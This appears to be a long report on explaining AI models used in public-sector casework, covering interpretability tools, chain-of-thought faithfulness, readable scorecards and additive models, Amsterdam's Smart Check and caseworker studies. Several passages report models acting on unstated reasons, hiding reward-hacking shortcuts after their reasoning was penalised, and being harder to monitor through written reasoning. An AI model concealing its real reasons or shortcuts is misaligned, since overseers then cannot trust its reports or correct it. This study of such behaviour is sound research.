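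In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. Well before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Such a lead would be useful to an agency with a malfunctioning model, particularly because a developer can confirm it in the training data.

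Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a harder test. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and asked an automated auditor to find the motive. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had the text descriptions but not the data that had instilled the motive, and less than 3% of the time with other tools for examining the model's internals. This is a large relative improvement, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can't certify that a model has no hidden motive.

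The descriptions also contain false statements at a rate the researchers call substantial, and further training did not reduce that rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were right more often than claims that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check them with other methods.

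That is reasonable practice in a laboratory, but individual decisions usually depend on details. A description might correctly indicate that a model was processing something about housing but add an eviction that never happened. A caseworker could catch that error by reading the file, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no file to compare it with. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation it describes.

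Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a less compute-intensive technique that uses one linear map per layer to identify concepts the model represents partway through its computation. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

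The leading laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted during 2025 from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December, emphasising safety work that is useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers have found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

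If the company that built the model, with full access to it, does not rely mainly on these translations, a benefit agency has little basis for doing so. The tests described above also used photographs, medical images and general-purpose language models, so they do not establish how reliable concept labels would be for benefit claims or child-welfare reports, where the data are different and a wrong label affects people. An agency would have to repeat the checks on its own model and records.

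### Whether written reasons are faithful

Language models can also give reasons for their answers without any special tool. Many now write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and any of them will write a justification afterwards if asked. Because a model generates text from left to right, a justification written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. Steps written before the answer may have helped, but the model can also reach its answer through internal computation that never appears in the text.

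An explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that actually produced the output. Faithfulness differs from factual accuracy and from plausibility, which is how convincing a reader finds the explanation. For example, a model might recommend a review because of a claimant's surname but give as its reason that her rent doubled in March. If her rent did double, the explanation is plausible and accurate but unfaithful.

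Researchers can't observe the true reasons directly, so they plant one. They ask a question, add a cue that points to a particular answer, and ask again. If the answer switches to the one the cue suggests, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The result is a simple proportion:

faithfulness = explanations that mention the cue ÷ answers that the cue changed

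Suppose an agency asks a language model for recommendations on 100 files, then asks again after adding to each file a note that a previous officer found the claimant "difficult". The model changes its recommendation to a review in 40 cases and mentions the note in 10 of those, so its faithfulness on this test is 25%. Some recommendations would have changed without the note, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. A careful tester estimates how many by asking the original question twice.

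In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and planted hints are artificial. But the hints were conspicuous, and a model that omits obvious influences is unlikely to report subtle ones more reliably.

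Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined this approach with their text descriptions. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with background instructions revealing that a scoring rule rewarded even numbers. Without this information, the model always gave an odd number. When it had the information, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers altered those activations to represent a penalty for even numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the reward was a real, unstated reason for its answers. The behaviour was sensitive to the exact wording of the instructions, so the experiment is an illustration, not an estimate of how often models act on unstated reasons.

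Tests that plant an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it can prove that an explanation left something out, but not that it is complete, because they detect only the influences the tester thought to plant. Researchers can also cut or alter the chain of thought partway and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model did not need those steps, even if they look sensible.

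Newer models may be harder to understand from their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer or more polished text would not resolve this concern, because it could still omit reasoning the model used.

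### What happens when developers penalise the reasoning

Training a model to write acceptable reasons is a risky way to improve them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. A shortcut here means getting a high mark without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does nothing else.

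According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

For every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, 11 were silent and 89 were discussed. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end, with about 46 silent and 80 discussed. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while discussed ones fell by only a tenth. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement while the behaviour got worse.

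In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not feed into any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

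A public agency could make the same mistake with good intentions. If it adapts a language model to draft recommendations, and staff mark down any draft that cites a claimant's nationality, the model will learn to stop citing nationality. It may still use nationality, but staff can no longer tell from the drafts. The agency would do better to remove the nationality field and its obvious proxies, or to change the nationality on a sample of files and compare the recommendations, without penalizing the written reasoning.

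### Language models in casework

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, tested two language model tools in asylum cases and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making system* (2025). The written record in these cases can run to many pages, and a wrong decision can put someone's life at risk. Officials still made the decisions, but one tool summarised asylum interview transcripts and the other searched and summarised official guidance on conditions in applicants' home countries.

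The summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. About 9% of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the pilot weak evidence about whether a busy caseworker would notice a faulty summary without help.

A summary like this can influence a decision without being a reason for it. If an applicant described two periods of detention and the summary includes only the second, the caseworker may see a gap in the story and doubt it. The refusal letter will then truthfully state that the caseworker found the account inconsistent, but the omission in the summary will have caused the apparent inconsistency, and the applicant may never see that summary.

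When a summary includes references to the transcript, a caseworker can read the cited passages and check whether the applicant said what the summary reports. But the model can't cite a passage it left out, so someone has to read the whole transcript to find omissions, which takes up the time the tool was supposed to save. Agencies can at least read a random sample of transcripts in full, along with the transcript of any case heading for refusal, where an omission is likely to do the most harm.

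Asking the model why it omitted the first detention would not help much. It might reply that the passage seemed repetitive, but it would generate that reply afterward, with no record of its earlier computation beyond the words on the page, and another run might give a different answer. A better test is to change the input and repeat the summary. If the first detention appears when the interviewer's question is shorter or the applicant's country is different, the agency has learned something about the tool that the model's own explanation would probably not have revealed.

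Similar limits apply when an agency has a language model recommend a decision and write the reasons, whatever their legal status. A caseworker can check each stated fact against the file and judge whether the facts support the recommendation under the rules. If they do, the agency has a defensible argument for the decision, just as a lawyer can write a sound argument for a conclusion somebody else reached. But the caseworker cannot tell from this argument why the model recommended refusal in this case and approval in a similar one. If she signs the text as her own reasons, she also needs to have reached the conclusion herself, which is hard to establish if she saw the recommendation before opening the file.

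## Models built to be readable

An agency that uses a readable model does not need a post-hoc explanation. For data that fit in a table, the usual choices are a points scorecard, a short decision tree or an additive model. All three learn from past cases, as a neural network does, but the agency restricts them to a form people can follow.

### How software fits them and people read them

A scorecard is a weighted sum with few terms and whole-number weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a five-line scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A person gets a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a predicted risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with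 two prior arrests who meets none of the other conditions scores 2, so the predicted risk is 73.1%.

Software chose both the lines and the points. In one version of the method, it looks for the model that makes this total as small as possible:

share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of terms

λ is how much accuracy the agency would give up to have one term fewer. If λ is 0.01, a term stays only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Fitting an ordinary weighted sum and rounding the weights is much easier, but Rudin reports that the results tend to be inaccurate.

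The same formula works for decision trees if it counts end points instead of terms. In the running example, two questions are enough to reproduce the agency's reviews: whether the claimant has an irregular income and, if so, whether she has recently changed address. Suppose the income question alone gets 15% of past cases wrong, and adding the address question reduces this to 12%. With λ at 0.01, the software keeps the address question, but it would reject another question that reduced the error by only half a percentage point. Older methods add one question at a time and never reconsider the earlier ones, so they may use 200 conditions when five would be enough.

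A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each x is a feature, and each f converts a value into points. The terms with two features are optional and represent interactions. To read the model, a person looks up each value on its curve and each pair on a coloured grid (a heatmap), then adds the points. For yes/no outcomes, the software converts the total into a probability.

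The explainable boosting machine, a popular version, builds each feature's curve by adding up many tiny decision trees. The software goes through the features repeatedly, and each new tree uses one feature to correct a little of the remaining error. It then fits grids for the pairs of features that account for most of the error still left.

One pairwise term represents the running example's learned model exactly:

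score = 10 + 20A + 10B + f(A, B), where f is 40 if both facts hold and 0 otherwise

Without that term, an additive model can only approximate the scores. If the four combinations of facts are equally common, the best fit is 40A + 30B, which gives scores of 0, 40, 30 and 70 instead of 10, 30, 20 and 80. Every score is off by 10 points, but the model still sends only claimants with both facts to review.

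Even an exact additive model can be written in more than one way. An analyst could write the same learned model as 40A + 30B plus a grid that adds 10 points when both facts or neither hold and subtracts 10 when only one does. Every score stays the same, but the line for irregular income now shows 40 points instead of 20. An agency that publishes such a model should also publish the convention it used to separate the curves from the grids.

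### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that agencies making high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. If an explanation agreed with the model on every case, the agency could use the explanation and discard the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives it cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

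An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but be wrong about which features the model uses. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler formula, which included race, to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use race only indirectly, through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

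Complicated tools are also easier to use wrongly. COMPAS forms have more than 130 entries, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A scorecard lists every factor it counts, so judges would see that seriousness was missing.

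Her alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

Rudin discusses two possible laws. The first would forbid organisations from deploying a black box for certain decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The second, weaker law would only require them to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A public body could adopt the weaker rule voluntarily with little extra work, since it would only have to train a few more models on data it already holds.

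The logical part of Rudin's argument works best against methods such as LIME, which substitute a simpler formula for the model. It has less force against a counterfactual, which reports one of the model's own results exactly. COMPAS is mainly an example of secrecy, because Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that the model would be readable if the company published it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, share her distrust of post-hoc explanations but warn that a readable model will sometimes be less accurate, including in medicine. Rudin calls it a myth that readability must reduce accuracy and says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

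### How much accuracy readability costs

On public-sector data, readable models usually predict almost as well as complex ones. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues predicted which applicants to Danish higher education would complete their degrees in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024). Ranking applicants by grade average and study programme gave an AUC of at most 0.646. Logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, reached 0.685 using summaries of applicants' grades, and boosted trees did no better. A transformer, a neural network that processed the grades in sequence, reached 0.696, so logistic regression had already achieved most of the improvement over ranking.

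*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared seven types of model on two more tasks. One was to find Portuguese pupils at risk of failing, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to find houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know where to inspect.

| Task | Measure | Best readable model | Best complex model |
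|---|---|---|---|
| Danish students | AUC | 0.685 | 0.696 |
| Portuguese pupils | Overall accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Portuguese pupils | Share correct in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| King County houses | Overall accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| King County houses | Share correct in the top 25% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The last row shows why the choice of measure matters. If assessors could inspect 5,000 houses, the complex model would pick about 350 more of the right ones, although the two models have almost the same overall accuracy. An agency should compare models at the number of cases it can handle.

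An agency should also compare the accuracy it would gain from a less readable model with what more staff would achieve. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines predictions of how long German jobseekers will stay unemployed. Its boosted-tree model accounted for only 15% of the variation. With this model, screening 10% of jobseekers found 28% of those who became long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. When capacity was limited, screening another 10% of jobseekers reached more of the worst-off than improving the model to explain another 10 percentage points of the variation. An agency that loses a little accuracy by choosing a readable model may therefore be able to make up for it by screening more people.

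Readable models fall further behind when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on such data but remain competitive on most tabular datasets, particularly small ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within about 0.04 of boosted trees on five datasets and trailed by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two.

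*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as competitive with boosted trees and random forests on standard datasets, including one on census income. However, when Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, they found no stable ranking for yes/no outcomes, so an agency has to try several on its own records. Methods that search for very small models also took much longer to train.

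Complex models are improving too, especially on small datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tested TabPFN-3, a neural network pre-trained on many other tables. Its AUC was about 4.5% higher than that of boosted trees on two datasets with fewer than 6,000 loans, but only 0.2% to 0.4% higher on two with 80,000 or more. Many agencies have only a few thousand labelled cases, so older comparisons may understate how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a readable model. Pre-training may also improve readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pre-trained network that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

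### Equally good models with different reasons

The running example's scorecard and learned model send the same people to review, so the agency can choose the scorecard without changing any decisions. Model multiplicity, where many models predict about equally well, can be useful because one of those models may well be readable. An agency that uses a black box should be able to show that it looked for a readable one.

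Multiplicity also weakens any claim that a model has found the true causes. The scorecard and the learned model differ on whether the effect of a change of address depends on income. The agency's new records may never show which is closer to the truth, because the agency reviews only claimants with both facts and doesn't learn how often other claims contain errors. Reviewing a small random sample of claims would provide that evidence. Even then, the agency would know only that errors are more common among people who have moved, not that moving causes them.

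Two equally accurate models can make different decisions. If each is wrong about 20% of people, they could be wrong about the same people, or they could be wrong about entirely different people and disagree on 40% of cases. Before an agency switches to a readable model, it should count how many people would get a different result.

Choosing a type of model still leaves a choice among models of that type. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have visibly different curves, and examines which best suits a particular user. A caseworker may reasonably prefer a smooth curve to a jagged one, but her preference is not evidence that the smooth curve is closer to the truth.

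### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a readable model for a task much like the running example. It would decide which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits. Caseworkers had been making this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher proportion that found wrongdoing.

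It chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including an applicant's total assets, previous benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The training data were poorly suited to the task. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tested the model with the city's help, says in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

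Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on recent applications and had experts recheck those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
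| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By most of these measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

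To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For applicants with non-Western nationalities, they gave less weight to cases that had warranted investigation and more to cases that had not. They did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. The difference in wrong flags almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

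The city's Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients, still objected. Its comments had persuaded the city to drop some features, including age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since suspicious cases were much more common in the training data than in reality. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias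 is harder to explain.

The project's manager wanted to keep testing for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although it had found in its own tests that they were biased too.

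Readability helped outsiders examine the system. The council could argue about individual features, and the city could release versions of the model, which reporters used to score an imaginary applicant. But nationality was not among the 15 features, so no curve could show how often the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people. Measuring that required investigation results for each group, as it would have for a neural network. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests and city staff ran them.

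A readable model did not prevent misleading public statements either. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do, but the live pilot supported neither claim.

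### When a readable form is not enough

An additive model with 400 features has 400 curves and 79,800 possible pairs of features. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold five to nine items in mind at once, so even Smart Check's 15 curves are too many to consider together. A caseworker can still look up the largest contributions to one applicant's score, and these are exact. But if two features are correlated, the model may have arbitrarily divided their effect between their two curves.

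*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that additive models are harder to read when they have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose an agency's model has separate scores for granting, refusing and referring an application. A missing document might raise the score for refusal but make refusal less likely, because it raises the score for referral even more.

People may also misread small models. Bell and colleagues asked education and property workers to predict a model's output and identify its most important feature. On average, they did no better with readable models than with black boxes, and they found the readable ones more confusing. Many who saw a tree diagram assumed the question at the top was the most important. Some participants misunderstood the task, so the results probably understate their ability. An agency should still test a "readable" model on the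 people who will use it.

Unfamiliar features make any model harder to understand, and they confused child welfare screeners even when the model was a plain weighted sum. Text and images are a more basic problem because the meaning of a word or pixel depends on what surrounds it, so readers learn little from a curve for one word or pixel alone. An agency can first convert a letter or photograph into named facts, as concept bottleneck models do, and put those into a scorecard, but any errors in the conversion will carry over into the score.

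### Checking explanations against legal rules

Some hybrid systems use readable legal rules to check the explanation for a decision, without changing the decision process. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents one built for CalFresh, California's food-aid programme. A language model translates each regulation into a logical rule with its legal citation attached. It also translates the reasons in the agency's letter, and software extracts the facts from the record of the applicant's appeal. A solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then compares the reasons, the facts and the decision with the law.

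In one case, San Diego County sent a man a letter stopping his benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The record showed an income of $2,678.41 a month and a limit of $2,082, so the solver found the letter consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income regulation.

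They repeated this with 50 real cases, testing each with its original decision and with the opposite one. The solver was right about 98% of the time. It was less reliable at identifying the relevant regulation, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases. Reversing a decision creates an obvious contradiction, so the test does not show how well the system would catch subtle mistakes. The result also depends on encoding the right rule. The man's record contained another income limit, $1,354, so the answer for someone earning $1,700 would depend on which limit applied.

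An agency could use such a check to catch an invalid legal reason before sending a letter. But a letter can pass even if the income figure is a clerk's mistake, or the stated reason is lawful but had nothing to do with the model's output. The check also requires a legal rule to compare the letter with. Regulations set the income limit for food aid, but they do not usually specify how many points a change of address should add to a claimant's risk score.

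## What officials do with explanations

Explanations are useful to caseworkers if they lead to better decisions. Experiments with laypeople and fraud analysts have produced little evidence that they do, although people often say they like explanations. In some studies, a risk score with no explanation has improved decisions.

### Four outcomes

Researchers can measure how accurate the final decisions are, how often people detect the model's errors, how much they rely on the model, and how long they take. These outcomes can move in different directions. Suppose a benefit agency's model makes the right recommendation on 80 of 100 files, and a caseworker accepts or overrides each one. These figures are invented:

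| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 80 | 82 |
| Recommendations accepted (of 100) | 80 | 94 |

Accuracy rises by two points overall. The caseworker now rejects only 2 of the model's correct recommendations instead of 10, an error called underreliance, but accepts 16 of its 20 wrong ones instead of 10, which is called overreliance or automation bias. The agency might welcome the change, but the claimants whose files the model got wrong would be worse off.

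Trust and satisfaction are separate from task performance, and researchers usually measure them with questionnaires. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which people's confidence or their opinion of an explanation did not predict how well they did the task. The paper also criticises experiments that ask people to guess the model's output, which officials rarely need to do.

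Testing whether explanations help requires a comparison with predictions alone. In a 2018 study, five anaesthetists were better at spotting patients at risk of low blood oxygen when they had predictions with SHAP explanations than when they worked unaided. But nobody saw the predictions without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

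*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw eight facts about each flat. The model used either two of them (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its predictions. With one exception, everyone saw the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

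In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. Having any model improved people's estimates, though they would have done better by simply accepting its predictions.

The main test of error detection used a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. Although the formula showed why the prediction was too high, people who could see it gave estimates closer to that prediction than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

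In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers then measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the simple model with a visible formula and the complex model with a hidden one. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who did not.

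In the fourth experiment, the researchers warned some participants that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula largely disappeared. This fits the researchers' view that people who were busy reading the formula overlooked the odd flat. An agency could try both asking caseworkers for their own view first and flagging unusual records. But the participants were not professionals, and a complete formula differs from a short list of reasons for one case, so the effect may differ in size in casework.

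### Child-welfare screeners and Sibyl

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 child-welfare screeners and supervisors in Colorado. Their model was the one mentioned earlier, in which missing dates of birth lowered the risk score. Three teams first reviewed past reports with only the score. They tended to ignore scores that conflicted with their own view, and one team wished it knew how the model had calculated the scores.

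The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool with several displays. One uses SHAP to show how much each factor contributed to the score. Another, the sandbox, lets screeners change facts and see the new score. Others show which factors matter most overall and what children with a given score had in common. Screeners objected to a display of similar past cases because it could encourage biased or self-fulfilling decisions, so the researchers left it out of the main study.

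In that study, 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience used Sibyl on simulated cases. The table shows the share of case reviews in which they gave each answer.

| Answer | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Factor contributions were helpful | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox was helpful | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor distributions were helpful | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Overall factor importance was helpful | 0% | 0% |
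| Used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" | 15.6% | 46.4% |

One non-expert who could not follow a case description decided to "completely defer to the model here". Screeners reported relying on the model much less, presumably because they could use their own judgement instead.

The study shows that screeners want to know which factors affected a score. It cannot show whether knowing this improves their decisions, because the factor data were synthetic and the cases had no real outcomes. Zytek and colleagues also sorted 41 comments about what increased trust in the model. The most common reason, given in 10 of them, was that the score matched the screener's intuition. If screeners trust an explanation mainly when they agree with the model, it will not help them much when they are wrong.

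### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Amarasinghe and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, ran a test much closer to real work. Three professional analysts reviewed past purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved low-risk purchases and rejected the riskiest, leaving analysts to review the uncertain ones, about 15% of which were fraudulent. The analysts could approve each purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

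The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the purchase price, and a wrongly blocked sale as 0.8 times the price, since the customer might pay another way or come back later. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. Explanations listed six features. Two conditions used fake explanations, with either random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

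| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 seconds | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter (another attribution method) | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 seconds | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 seconds | 2.6% |
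| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds | 1.6% |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate. The times include ten minutes for each escalation, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer purchases. Revenue losses did not fall significantly, because the score mostly reduced wrongly blocked sales rather than missed frauds, which cost more.

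Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure of decision quality, and it slowed the analysts down. It also made them more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They were less confident with the fake explanations than with the real ones, so they could tell the difference, but their decisions were about equally good with both.

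Three analysts are a small sample, and each condition included only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 40% with the real explanations. This difference was not statistically significant, but it would matter if it were real. The analysts also saw the explanation methods in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparison.

*How can I choose an explainer* (2021) reported a more favourable result from an earlier experiment with the same analysts. Accuracy fell when analysts saw the score, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But half the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, analysts could not escalate cases, and every mistake counted equally. A benefit agency could get a similarly misleading result if it piloted explanations on files in which half the claims contained errors.

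### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, according to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The original version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed staff the highest score, from 1 to 20, without explanation.

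A software fault made it possible to study how staff responded to the tool's mistakes. Database queries sometimes returned zeros for values that were not zero, so the tool displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The scores influenced which reports staff investigated. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for reports with the highest predicted risk of removal rose from 58% to 71%.

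Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. If staff had followed the displayed scores blindly, the two rates would have been similar. More than half of the investigations into reports that should have scored higher led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the other investigations, which suggests that staff had recognised real risks.

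Staff were less successful when the displayed score was too high. The tool flagged reports with the highest removal scores, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. A later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found a slight automation bias where the approval rule applied, although staff overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. In both studies, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the model should have produced, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

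Staff could look up the original records and hear what the caller had said, and many had learned the job without the tool. An explanation might have helped them find the fault, for example by listing "past referrals: 0" for a family with a long history. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it might also have discouraged staff from checking the records, and their data cannot show which effect it would have had.

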